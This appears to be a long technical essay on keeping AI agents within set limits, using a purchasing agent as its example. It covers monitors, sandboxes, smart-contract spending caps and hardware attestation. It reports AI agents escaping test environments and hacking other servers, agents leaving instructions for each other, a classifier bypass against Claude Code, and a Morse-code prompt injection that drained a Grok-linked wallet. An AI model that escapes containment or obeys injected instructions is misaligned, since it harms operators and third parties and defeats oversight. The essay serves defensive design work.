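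A designer will find more of these gaps by starting from what needs protection than by going through the agent's list of tools. To protect the bank account, the designer lists every program that can move money and leaves the agent a route to only one. Keeping the bank credential off the agent's machine, as aiAuthZ's broker does, protects the account even against channels that nobody has thought of. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic on this advantage. But some orders require the model to read customer records, and a record in the context can leak through any output that another program might interpret. The company can convert the summary to plain text, remove links and set the clerk's email program not to load images, but it will be less sure of having found every route for information than every route for money.

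### Flaws in the enforcing software

A correctly placed monitor can still contain a programming error. *When AI goes rogue* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left isolated test environments in 2026 and broke into other organisations' servers. After these incidents, designers can hardly assume that a model will not exploit such errors.

An agent is more likely to escape when the boundary around it includes more software. Suppose it can reach 20 services, any of which would let it out if it had a usable flaw, and the model has an independent 2 percent chance of finding one in each. By the same formula as for repeated malicious emails, it gets out about 33 percent of the time. These percentages are invented, but a more capable model would have a better chance against all 20 services at once. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses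 a warning from the security company Trail of Bits about virtual machines, which are programs that imitate a complete computer to keep whatever runs inside away from the real one. After testing OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber, Trail of Bits concluded that an ordinary virtual machine cannot contain an agent with modern hacking skills, because it exposes too much code to attack. Even a feature that seems harmless, such as a display, adds to the danger.

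That warning is about agents that can run their own programs. The purchasing agent's model can attack only the code that parses its tool calls, the monitor, and any system that receives its text through the tools. Machine-checked proofs like Tether's can reduce the errors in the monitor.

A second barrier helps if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. The company could keep most of its 50,000 euros in an account that the agent's machines cannot reach, and have separate software bring the agent's account up to 2,000 euros at midnight. If the bank allows no overdraft and no other money comes in, the day's payments cannot exceed 2,000 euros even if the model takes over the monitor. The cap then depends on the bank and the midnight transfer. If each barrier had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be only 0.25 percent. Running two monitors on one operating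 system would help much less, because a single flaw in that system could defeat both.

Adding another model as a barrier creates new problems. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a classifier determines which commands can run without a person's approval. Rehberger reported an attack on it that he says works 80 percent of the time. According to Willison, in a few runs Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command to end it. A fixed rule could fail in the same way. Because enforcement can also block good actions, a designer should give people a way to shut the agent down that doesn't go through the monitor.

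### The dispute over isolation

Security specialists and AI safety researchers have drawn different lessons from the incidents of 2026. Many security specialists blame poor engineering. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have broken out and attacked most networks in the same way. He thinks the events surprise only people who assumed OpenAI's isolation was sounder than it was. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise attributes the OpenAI incident to identifiable violations of old principles.

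The opposing view is that the incidents are mainly a failure of alignment, the attempt to give models the aims their developers intend. As Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan summarise this view in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, agents will learn to hide their reasoning, and such incidents will become more common and more damaging as agents become more capable. If that is right, a company that relies on isolation depends on its engineers finding every flaw before its models do.

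Kapoor and Narayanan think that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents remains unsolved. They would still put additional money into control (measures outside the model) before alignment, because they expect it to achieve more. They also want companies to turn known techniques into usable tools and to change how they are run so that engineers use those tools. They concede that their earlier work was too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

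That concession weakens the case for relying on isolation, because a sound boundary that engineers could build gives no protection if companies under pressure don't build it. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, gives the example of a team at OpenAI that saw a sign of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May but didn't act until early July. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist whose group has been designing hardware and software to make such escapes harder, told the Harvard Gazette that some people had dismissed them as science fiction only last year. He cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the companies' accounts, which limits how much either side can prove from them.

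In a passage that Willison reproduces, the cryptographer Green describes a danger that isolating each agent more strongly would not remove. Agents in separate sandboxes had left instructions for one another in shared storage, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green points out that email, chat services and shared documents could also carry instructions between agents that different people run independently. An instruction that takes over one agent and gets it to pass the instruction on would then spread like a computer worm.

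The purchasing agent has to exchange emails with suppliers, some of which may have agents of their own. If an email takes over the agent's model and the model forwards the text to the other 39 suppliers, no software has failed and nothing has escaped, because writing to suppliers is part of the job. Labels could stop the forwarding, but they would also stop many useful replies. Without labels, preventing the forwarding depends on how well the model resists such emails. Enforcing the cap doesn't depend on the model's resistance, so the security specialists are right that good engineering is enough for that requirement. For a programming agent that can run any command, they have not yet shown that anyone can build the necessary boundary and keep it sound as models improve.

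## Can the rules be put beyond the operator's reach?

The monitors described so far restrict the model but not the operator. The purchasing company can raise its cap to 20,000 euros, add a forty-first supplier, switch the monitor off, or take the bank credential and pay somebody by hand. This is usually fine, because the money and the rules are the company's own. It becomes a problem when somebody else relies on the rules. For example, a lender might provide the 50,000 euros on condition that at most 2,000 leave the account per day, and only to the 40 approved suppliers. The lender needs these rules to hold even if the company's managers decide to break them.

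### Dividing the operator's power

The simplest remedy is to give the credential to another organisation. If the bank enforces the cap and has promised the lender not to change it without the lender's consent, the company can't withdraw more than the cap by editing its own monitor. But, as Szabo would point out, the bank can now break the rule alone, so the lender is vulnerable to the bank instead.

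Requiring several signatures also prevents misconduct without relying on any single organisation to be honest. If a change to the rules needs $k$ of $n$ signatures, $k$ dishonest signers can force it through, and $n-k+1$ signers can block it by refusing. Suppose the company, the lender and an accountant each have a key and any two can change the rules. The company then needs one accomplice. If all three must sign, it needs two, but losing one key makes the rules permanently unchangeable. These numbers hold only if the signers read what they sign and different parties hold the keys, since an administrator with all three keys on one laptop could change the rules alone.

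A delay prevents a violation only if somebody notices the change in time and can act on it. Suppose a looser rule takes effect seven days after the company proposes it, and the lender may withdraw the remaining money in the meantime. Under a rolling cap, at most 14,000 euros can leave in those seven days, so the lender can recover at least 36,000 euros from a full account. A lender who isn't watching, or has no right to withdraw, is protected for only those seven days. Stricter rules should take effect immediately, since the company may need to stop a theft.

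A public log reveals misconduct but does not prevent it. If the company pays 30,000 euros to a manager's cousin, the lender finds out after the money has gone. The prospect of discovery may deter a manager who will need another loan, but not one who is about to disappear. The log must also be complete. Hash links like aiAuthZ's can expose an altered entry, but not a payment that bypassed the logging program and was never recorded.

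### An account controlled by a program

A smart contract can enforce the lender's conditions without a bank. It is a program stored on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers, called validators, maintain together. Every validator runs the program on the same input and must get the same result, so no single operator decides the outcome.

On Ethereum, a blockchain built to run such programs, a private key controls each ordinary account. The key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign transactions. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, calls such a key a bearer asset, meaning that, like cash, it gives control to whoever has it. An agent with the key could spend everything in the account. In a smart contract account, a program controls the money, and each key has only the powers that the program gives it. The company and the lender could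 divide the keys as follows.

| Key | Holder | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| First owner key | The company | Cancels the session key alone; changes the rules only together with the lender |
| Second owner key | The lender | Cancels the session key alone; changes the rules only together with the company |
| Session key | The program that signs for the agent | Pays listed suppliers within the cap until the key expires |

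The agent's software creates the session key and asks the owners to authorise it. Ethereum's *ERC-7715* defines a format for such requests, which name the account that will use the permission, the type and size of the allowance, and any expiry time. The owner's wallet program displays the request, and the owner can approve or refuse it and can later revoke the permission. In MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions*, which uses this format, the session account exists only to request and use permissions and holds no tokens, so a thief who takes it over gets only the allowance.

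Ethereum's *ERC-4337*, a standard for smart contract accounts, specifies how a payment then proceeds.

1. The model writes `pay(supplier=17, amount=1150)`. The controller turns this into a *UserOperation*, a message that contains the account's address, the call the account should make, a serial number and the highest acceptable fees. The controller signs it with the session key, which the model never sees.
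2. A *bundler* collects such messages from many users and submits them together to the *EntryPoint*, a contract that all these accounts share.
3. The EntryPoint asks the account to validate the message. The account checks that the request comes from the EntryPoint and that the signature fits. The signature covers the identity of the blockchain and the EntryPoint's address, so nobody can reuse the message elsewhere, and the serial number prevents a second use in the same place. The account also returns the times between which the message is valid, which can enforce the session key's expiry date.
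4. If validation fails, the EntryPoint must skip the message. If it succeeds, the EntryPoint calls the account again, and the account makes the payment.

A bundler can leave out a payment, but it can't change the amount or the recipient without invalidating the signature. ERC-4337 leaves the limits on both to each account's own code. For the purchasing agent, the code might look like this in simplified form:

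```
pay(supplier, amount):
    require the session key is valid and has not expired
    require supplier is on the list
    require amount > 0 and spent_today + amount <= 2000
    spent_today = spent_today + amount
    send amount to the address stored for supplier
```

If any line fails, the validators undo the whole call and no money moves. The amount check is the same one the monitor used, so the earlier proof of the cap applies here too. Payments can go only to listed suppliers because the contract itself looks up the address. Both rules also bind a thief who steals the session key and a company manager who uses it.

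The fault with two simultaneous payments can recur here. The EntryPoint validates all the messages in a bundle before executing any of them. If an account checks the total during validation but updates it only during execution, two payments in one bundle can both pass the check and together exceed the cap. Bundlers are supposed to accept only one message per account in a bundle, but accounts that have put down a deposit are exempt, and a dishonest bundler could ignore the rule. The code above avoids the fault by checking and updating the total in the same call.

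Money can also leave the account through fees. Whoever signs the message sets the maximum fee, and the bundler chooses the address that collects it. A thief who has the session key and works with a bundler could therefore send the account's fee money to an address that isn't on any allowlist. The account should limit fees during validation, or hold very little of the currency it pays them in.

Base's *Spend Permissions* describes a simpler contract for spending caps that is already in use on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. The account's owner approves a spender, a token, an allowance per period, and start and end times, and can revoke the permission at any time. But the contract sends the money to the spender and does not control where it goes next. If the spender is the agent's own account, the contract enforces the cap but not the supplier list. The allowance also resets each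 period, so it has the same weakness around the reset as the daily cap has around midnight.

### Keys that outrank the contract

*EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) lets the holder of an ordinary Ethereum account's key add contract code to the account. The holder signs a message containing the address of code on the ledger, and Ethereum runs that code whenever somebody calls the account. The code can accept keys with limited permissions, such as one that may spend up to 1 percent of the balance per day.

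This protects the holder from an agent that has only the weaker key, but it does not protect the lender, because the original key keeps all its powers. If the company has that key, it can sign an ordinary transfer that never runs the code, replace the code, or remove it.

*EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024), a draft, would let the account's code permanently disable the original key. However, some token contracts accept a signed *permit*, which allows somebody else to take tokens from the signer's account. These contracts check the signature themselves, so they would still accept the disabled key. If the company's tokens work this way, the company could still sign a permit that lets somebody else take them all. For now, the lender should insist on an account that began as a contract and never had such a key.

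Contract accounts can have a similar weakness. According to ERC-4337, most of them will probably be upgradeable. Often the money stays at one address while a stored pointer determines which code runs, so anyone who can change the pointer can replace the cap. Ethereum's website lists this as a drawback, because users must trust an outside team not to switch them to an unsafe contract. If the company alone can upgrade the account, the lender is barely better off than with the company's own monitor, although the change would be public.

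A contract that nobody can upgrade is safe from its owners, but a bug in it is permanent. The lender would probably do better to accept upgrades that need both owner keys, with a seven-day delay in case somebody steals both.

### What the contract still assumes

*Enforcement depends on honest validators.* A large enough group of dishonest validators could keep the lender's cancellation of the session key off the ledger while the agent continued to pay. They could also reverse payments that seemed final. Algithami notes that finality always depends on assumptions about how validators reach agreement, and that networks built on top of another blockchain add further assumptions.

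*The code is correct.* All ERC-4337 accounts rely on the EntryPoint, which the standard calls a "central trust point" that needs auditing and formal verification. The main property to verify is that the EntryPoint makes an account act only if that account has validated the message. Using one shared contract gives experts less code to check, but a flaw in it would affect every account. The code that EIP-7702 adds to an account is just as sensitive, and Buterin and colleagues warn that a badly written version can give an attacker almost complete control of the account.

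The numbers in the code must also be right. ChainCatcher reports that an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to send about 52,439 tokens and sent 52,439,283, perhaps because it misread the token's decimal places. A cap between those two amounts would have stopped the transfer. But a programmer who made the same mistake when setting the purchasing agent's cap would let it spend 2 million euros a day.

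*The tokens are worth euros.* The contract controls entries on a ledger. To spend euros through it, the company needs tokens that some issuer promises to exchange for euros, and the lender has to trust that issuer. The contract also controls only the tokens in its own account, so it can enforce a condition on the lender's 50,000 euros but not a promise about everything the company spends.

### Why the contract cannot recognise a genuine invoice

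Validators have to get identical results, so a contract can use only what is on the ledger or in the transaction. If it could fetch a web page, two validators might get different versions and disagree about the payment. It has no way to check what is in a warehouse. A person or program, called an *oracle*, has to write outside facts onto the ledger.

Like the monitor, the contract could compare each invoice with the order and the delivery, but it would need a message signed with the warehouse clerk's key stating that the goods had arrived. The signature shows only that someone with the key vouched for the delivery. The clerk works for the company, which could cheat the lender by inventing an order and having the clerk confirm it. Requiring a second signature from the delivery firm would make this harder, but the contract could still check only the signatures, not the delivery itself.

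Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, proposes an account that checks payments against *mandates* signed by the user. A mandate might allow an agent to buy up to three units of a product, at 100 dollars each, from a named vendor before a given date. The account's contract rejects any payment outside the mandate. It checks whether the user authorised the purchase, which a signature can settle, rather than whether an invoice is genuine. An invoice for paper that never arrived would still pass if the company had ordered the paper. Acharya concedes that an agent can act badly within its mandate.

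In the same proposal, Acharya claims that even the user who created the agent cannot secretly manipulate transactions. This protects the lender much less than it seems to. If the company is the user, it can sign a new mandate for a payment to anyone, and the contract will accept it. The ledger would record the payment with a reference to the mandate, so it would not be secret, but nothing would prevent it. Acharya's security analysis is also purely qualitative, with no implementation or attacks to test it.

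### Rules that stay off the chain

A rule suits a smart contract when everything the rule refers to is already on the ledger, such as the cap, the supplier list, the expiry date and the number of signatures. "Ask us about anything unusual" needs a person's judgement, so the contract can at most hold a payment until that person signs.

Other rules stay off the chain because the ledger is public. Competitors could read the purchasing company's supplier addresses, its spending limit and every payment. Acharya suggests hiding such details with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a payment obeys a rule without revealing the rule.

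A company may also want to be able to reverse some payments. A bank or a court can sometimes undo a mistaken transfer, but on a blockchain the recipient has to agree to send the money back.

Many of the rules that govern payments are about the people behind the accounts. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that software cannot become a trading partner in conventional finance until somebody has opened an account, passed identity and money-laundering checks, and settled who is liable for the software's mistakes. A contract can check that an approved institution has signed a statement about these matters, but the institution has to verify them. Gong therefore presents blockchains as a solution to particular coordination problems, not as a foundation for all finance. The lender in this example would still want an ordinary loan agreement, since no contract on the ledger can make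 the company repay money it has already spent.

### How a Morse code message emptied a wallet

On 4 May 2026, an attacker took 3 billion DRB tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at 150,000 to 200,000 dollars. The wallet was on the Base blockchain, and a trading agent called Bankrbot could make transfers from it.

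CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack. Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it. Whoever controls the X account is supposed to control the wallet. Grok's wallet contained a Bankr membership token, which apparently expanded its transfer permissions. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok treated it as an instruction to transfer funds, and Bankrbot sent the tokens.

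The blockchain carried out a transfer that Bankr's system had authorised. Nobody had to steal a private key, and the reports do not blame the validators. The assumption that outside data would be truthful failed. Bankr's system treated a public exchange on X as evidence of what the wallet's owner wanted, when it showed only what a stranger had got Grok to write.

An outsider may also have been able to loosen the rules. According to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*, the attacker had given Grok's wallet the membership token. In CryptoSlate's account, the attacker only found it there. If ThreatCluster is right, anyone willing to give the wallet a membership token could widen its permissions.

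ThreatCluster reports that 80 percent of the money was returned after people identified and contacted the attacker, but according to a report carried by MEXC, all of it was. A contract with a fixed list of recipients would have blocked the transfer even though Grok was deceived, as long as no gift could change the list.

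## What does a hardware attestation prove?

The lender might not need a blockchain if it could be sure the company's own monitor was enforcing the 2,000-euro cap. The company can publish the monitor's code, but the lender can't see whether the company's machine is running that code or an altered copy. Remote attestation provides evidence of which code is running. A chip signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded into an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and the lender can check that statement remotely.

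### From loaded code to signed document

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for a public program $f$. The program takes a public input $x$ and sometimes a secret input $s$, and outputs $r = f(x,s)$. If $f$ is the monitor, $x$ could be a payment request and $r$ the monitor's decision. The operator wants to convince a remote verifier that $r$ came from $f$.

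1. The hardware loads $f$ into an enclave and computes the measurement $m$, a hash of the loaded software. Changing even one byte of the software gives a different $m$.
2. The program runs and outputs $r$. It then computes the commitment $d = \mathrm{Hash}(x,r)$ and passes it to the hardware.
3. The hardware puts $m$ and $d$ into an attestation document $\sigma$ and signs it with a key that the operator cannot read.
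4. The verifier receives $x$, $r$ and $\sigma$, and checks that

$$\mathrm{Valid}(\sigma) \;\wedge\; m = m_f \;\wedge\; d = \mathrm{Hash}(x,r),$$

where $m_f$ is the measurement the verifier expects for $f$.

To check that $\sigma$ is valid, the verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to a company that vouches for the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how this works on AMD's server chips. A small separate processor on the chip measures the software and signs the document. The signing key derives from fuses that AMD sets during manufacturing, so the chain ends at AMD.

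Checking $d$ is useful only because the verifier knows what $f$ does. The hardware signs any commitment that the program gives it. A program that computed $d$ from an invented response would get an equally valid signature, and the verifier could detect this only because $m$ would be different.

The verifier also needs to know that the document is fresh. Otherwise the company could run the genuine monitor once, keep the document, switch to an altered monitor and show the lender the old document every month. To prevent this, the lender can require $x$ to include a new random number each month, chosen by the lender. Because $d$ covers $x$, no earlier document will match.

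The same protocol can also protect data sent to the program. The program generates a pair of encryption keys inside the enclave and has the hardware sign the public key along with $m$. Anyone who encrypts data with the public key then knows which program will be able to decrypt it.

### What the measurement has to match

On AMD's chips, $m$ is a 384-bit string, which means nothing to the lender by itself. If the company simply tells the lender which value belongs to the monitor with the cap, the lender is again taking the company's word.

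If the company publishes its source code, the lender can have an expert read it, compile it and compute $m_f$ independently. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always compiles to exactly the same bytes. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible. For example, a compiler may insert the date or a folder name, and then the expert gets a different hash from the same code. The company therefore has to fix the version of every build tool and remove details that vary between builds.

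The blog post *Transparency has value* argues that publishing the source with a container of the build tools can link the source to the program even when builds are not reproducible. Without reproducible builds, the verifier needs other evidence that those tools produced the program, such as a signed record from the machine that built it.

Every update also changes $m$, and the lender can't hire an expert for each one. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes that reviewers issue certificates for software and record them in public logs, which users can consult when they check an attestation. The framework's three levels differ in whether the reviewer is the company itself, an outside firm or the wider community. At the first level, the lender still relies on the company, but the company's claim is on record.

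Even a correct match only identifies the software. Asad and colleagues point out that the hardware will report the measurement of a backdoored program just as accurately as any other. The measurement also describes the software only as it was at launch, so $m$ stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug to take over the running program.

### Which side the enclave protects

A cloud company normally controls the hypervisor, the program that runs its customers' virtual machines, and can use it to read everything in their memory. AMD's design treats the hypervisor as an attacker. The chip encrypts each protected machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never gets, and it detects attempts to alter that memory. A cloud employee with full control of the hypervisor therefore cannot simply read the purchasing agent's customer records. The employee can still switch the agent off, because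 no chip can guarantee service when an attacker controls its power.

An enclave shields the program inside it from the rest of the machine, whereas a sandbox shields the machine and the network from the program. In an enclave, only the program's own code limits what it can do to the outside world. An agent in an enclave with an unrestricted bank credential can therefore pay out all 50,000 euros.

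Suppose an attacker emails the agent a false claim that supplier 17 has a new bank account. The email reaches the enclave over an encrypted connection, the model treats it as genuine, and the agent pays the attacker. If the program commits to its input and output in the usual way, $d$ covers the email and the payment, $m$ matches the published code, and the signature is valid. The attestation is true, because this software did make this payment after receiving this email, but the model was as vulnerable to the false email as it would have been on an ordinary server.

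If the model is hostile, the enclave may make it harder for the machine's owner to monitor the agent, because the owner can no longer inspect the enclave's memory. The owner has to rely on whatever logs the program inside produces.

### Attesting the payment cap

An attestation is most useful when the measured program guarantees something the verifier cares about. If the lender verifies that the enclave runs the small monitor from the earlier proof, then that proof of the cap applies to the running program, whatever the model outputs. The company can't loosen the rule without changing $m$.

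However, the proof still depends on a single monitor keeping its total all day. The company could restart the enclave at noon to clear a total held only in memory, run two attested copies side by side, or make payments through a second bank login. None of these actions changes $m$ or makes a check of $\sigma$ fail. The lender therefore also needs the total stored where the company can't reset it, and needs the bank to accept payment instructions only from that monitor.

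### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues studied a different kind of dishonesty. A developer offers an agent online and advertises a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls for safety, but skips it or runs a weaker version. Users can't inspect the agent, and the developer doesn't want to let them because its prompts are trade secrets.

The software therefore has two parts. The public program $f$ is a wrapper that contains the guardrail and handles everything going into or out of the agent. The private agent is the secret input $s$, which the developer loads after the hardware has measured $f$. Users can then verify the guardrail without seeing the agent.

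The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model, and ran it on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Here $f$ is a complete system image with a small Linux kernel, software libraries and a startup script. The script blocks the enclave's network access except through certain proxies, and starts a local server that is the agent's only route to a language model. This server applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. A second server obtains the signed documents. Amazon is the root of the certificate chain, so users must trust it to measure the image correctly, but they no longer have to trust the developer's claim that the guardrail ran.

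In a demonstration on Telegram, a user asks whether to put 20,000 dollars of savings into a newly launched token and requests an attested answer. The agent advises against it and offers the attestation document. In this demonstration, $d$ covers the response but not the question. A dishonest developer could therefore ask the guarded agent something harmless, get the answer "Yes, that is safe", and show that answer and its genuine document to someone who had asked about the token. The full design prevents this by including $x$ in the commitment.

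Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering, changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. Hashes and signatures make this result almost certain in advance, so the tests mainly confirm that the software performs its checks. The tests did not try to attack the enclave or exploit a flaw in $f$.

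The enclave made the agent slower because data had to pass through extra encryption and proxies. The researchers tested two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which extracts factual claims from a response and checks them by searching the web. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Step | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
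| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Response in the same test | 2.05 | 2.83 | 38% |
| Loki check | 15.96 | 20.41 | 28% |
| Response in the same test | 1.93 | 2.41 | 25% |

The paper gives the average increase as 34 percent, but that matches only the first two rows. The average across all four rows is about 30 percent. These figures are rough because times varied a lot between requests. Producing the document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds.

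The cost rose much more, from 1.04 cents per hour for an ordinary machine large enough for OpenClaw to 19.2 cents for the one with the enclave, or from about 8 dollars a month to 140. The enclave requires a larger machine because Nitro keeps the whole system image in memory. For a company whose agent handles 50,000 euros, this is probably a minor expense.

### When the guardrail is wrong

Llama Guard 3 recognised 54 percent of the unsafe texts in the test, and 41 percent of the texts it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81 percent of the false claims but failed to confirm 39 percent of the true ones. A response that the guardrail wrongly passes gets the same valid attestation document as any other.

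Publishing the guardrail also helps a dishonest developer, who can run a copy privately and try different wordings until a misleading text gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets false advice past its guardrail and then presents a valid proof to its readers. They warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety.

To reduce the risk, they suggest that users insist on guardrails that the research community considers best practice, since most users can't judge the code themselves. This would exclude guardrails that are weak by design. But a developer can keep testing ways around even the best public guardrail, and the attestation will not show how many attempts it took.

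### What the measurement leaves out

The measurement covers $f$ but not the private agent. If that agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might replace or disable the guardrail without changing $m$. Jin and colleagues propose allowing the developer to load only prompts and other text that cannot run as a program. That restriction seems necessary but not sufficient for an agent with a command-line tool, because a prompt can still cause the model to run such commands. The wrapper must also prevent the agent's tools from accessing the guardrail, for the same reason that a monitor must be tamper-proof.

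Attestation also doesn't cover what outside services do. In the experiments, every call to a language model left the enclave, including calls to Llama Guard 3, which the researchers reached through a company called OpenRouter. The attestation could therefore show that $f$ sent a text to OpenRouter and acted on the verdict, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced the verdict. The program can check the service's certificate to confirm that it has reached the genuine OpenRouter, but as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, the verifier has to trust what happens there.

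If OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 with another model, the measurement would stay the same. Any customer records in the agent's prompts also leave the enclave, so its encrypted memory can no longer protect them.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A provider can close the second gap by running the model itself on attested machines. Apple has done this since 2024 with *Private Cloud Compute*, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promises that the servers use a person's data only to answer the request, delete it afterwards and never make it available to anyone else, including Apple's staff. The servers have no remote command line for administrators, and only predefined logs and statistics can leave them.

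The user's device is the verifier. Apple keeps a public log of the measurements of all software releases for the service, and nobody can remove an entry without detection. The device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements appear in the log can read it. According to an Apple support page, if the device finds an inconsistency in the log, it does not send the request and alerts the user.

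The log makes it hard to give one person a special version of the software, because that version would need its own entry, which researchers could find. Apple also tries to prevent an attacker who has taken over one server from steering a chosen person's requests to it. An outside company relays the requests and hides the sender's network address, and each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers.

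According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can check the log for consistency, download each software release, and run and modify it in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to execute unattested code.

But Apple publishes source code for only some components. For the rest, researchers have to study compiled programs, which is slower than reading source code, and they can't rebuild a complete release to compare its measurement. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to publish the software. Until then, a device can send personal data to software that outsiders have not seen, and they could discover any misuse only afterwards.

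Users also have to rely on Apple's software on the device to do the checking, although Apple has released the source code of the component that does it.

The attestations do not cover the quality of the model's answers. Apple also commissions quarterly audits of how it sets up and protects the servers, but it states that the auditor gives no assurance about its AI services.

Google runs a comparable service called Private AI Compute. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has published a record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, and that devices will be able to verify the software before they send data. Google also plans to let the service store data between sessions, with the keys only on users' devices.

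In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for the most demanding tasks, including those in which a model uses tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that these servers use Intel processors and NVIDIA chips, and that the full set of protections would be phased in during a summer preview. An agent may need several servers for one task. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, describes servers that check other servers' attestations on behalf of the user's device. The device then relies on the checking server's attested code to check the others correctly.

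The checks on Apple's own servers ultimately rely on certificates that Apple issues. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. On Google's servers, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if an attacker compromised it. Apple alone still decides which software its devices accept.

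## Who must be trusted for an attestation to be true?

Suppose the purchasing company shows the lender an attestation of the monitor that enforces the 2,000-euro cap. The signature is valid and the measurement matches the published code. The lender can conclude that this code ran in an enclave only if nothing but a genuine chip could have made the signature and the chip measured everything that affects the code's behavior. Several parties could make one of these conditions false.

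| Party | What the lender relies on it to do |
|---|---|
| Chip designer | Certify only keys that belong to genuine chips, and keep its own keys secret |
| Firmware authors | Write code that measures the program correctly and protects the signing key |
| Cloud company | Keep attackers away from the machine |
| Anyone else who can touch the machine | Leave its memory and wiring alone |
| Publisher of the expected measurement | Name the program with the cap, not a doctored one |

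The chip designer has the most power, because verifiers accept any key that it certifies. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the designer also knows either each chip's attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that the US government could order Intel or AMD to hand over such secrets and forbid them to tell anyone. The essay calls this speculative and cites no case of it happening.

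The chip designer writes the firmware that signs attestations, and the cloud company often writes the firmware that starts the protected virtual machine. According to the essay, Google publishes and signs its cloud's start-up firmware only as a compiled program. A customer can check that the right program ran, but has to reverse engineer it to find out what it does.

The measurement can also miss code that the machine runs. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain code that the machine's kernel runs. In an attack called BadAML, researchers used such tables to get access to a protected machine's memory. If the measurement leaves out the tables, harmful ones don't change it. The essay says this omission is possible on Google's cloud.

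### The cloud company's two roles

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system for running protected programs on rented clusters of machines and lists whom its users have to trust. Users don't have to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the network or any administrator. They do have to trust the chip manufacturer and the "physical hardware host", meaning whoever houses and cables the machine. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that in a cloud, the company that houses the machine usually controls the host software too. Users of a cloud run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google therefore still have to trust that company with the physical machine, even though they don't have to trust the software it runs on the host.

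A customer can distrust a cloud company's administrators and still rely on its physical security. A rogue administrator, or an intruder in the company's network, controls software remotely. To attack the hardware, someone has to carry equipment past guards, attach it to a running server and return for the results, and several colleagues would probably notice. But this separation protects customers only from individuals and small groups. If the company's management decided to read the purchasing agent's customer records, it could give orders to both the administrators and the guards.

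Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues argue in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that a rational cloud company would not do this, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. That seems right for the records of one purchasing department. But the argument depends on incentives, so it is weaker for a very valuable secret or under a secret court order.

The lender suspects the purchasing company, not the cloud company, so it would be happy to rely on the cloud company's guards. But an ordinary attestation does not identify who houses the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) pointed this out before the attacks described below. The purchasing company could move the monitor from the cloud to a server in its own office, and the lender would get the same kind of document. In the Ritual essay's example,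 someone could run Google's published start-up code on a machine in a basement, and the attestation would look like one from Google's data centre.

The cloud company's host software can still learn some secrets, even though it is not trusted. It can observe which parts of memory a protected program uses, and when, without decrypting anything. Gascon, Gerlach and colleagues (2026) used such traces on Intel's TDX, a technology that protects whole virtual machines, to recover what users had typed to a language model. Intel excludes this kind of leak from its threat model, the statement of which attacks TDX is meant to resist.

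### Memory encryption that repeats itself

Two attacks that researchers disclosed in autumn 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed how much depends on the keeper of the building. Both exploit the way server chips encrypt an enclave's memory. If the chip stores the data $P$ at the address $a$ under the key $K$, the memory module receives

$$C = E_K(a, P).$$

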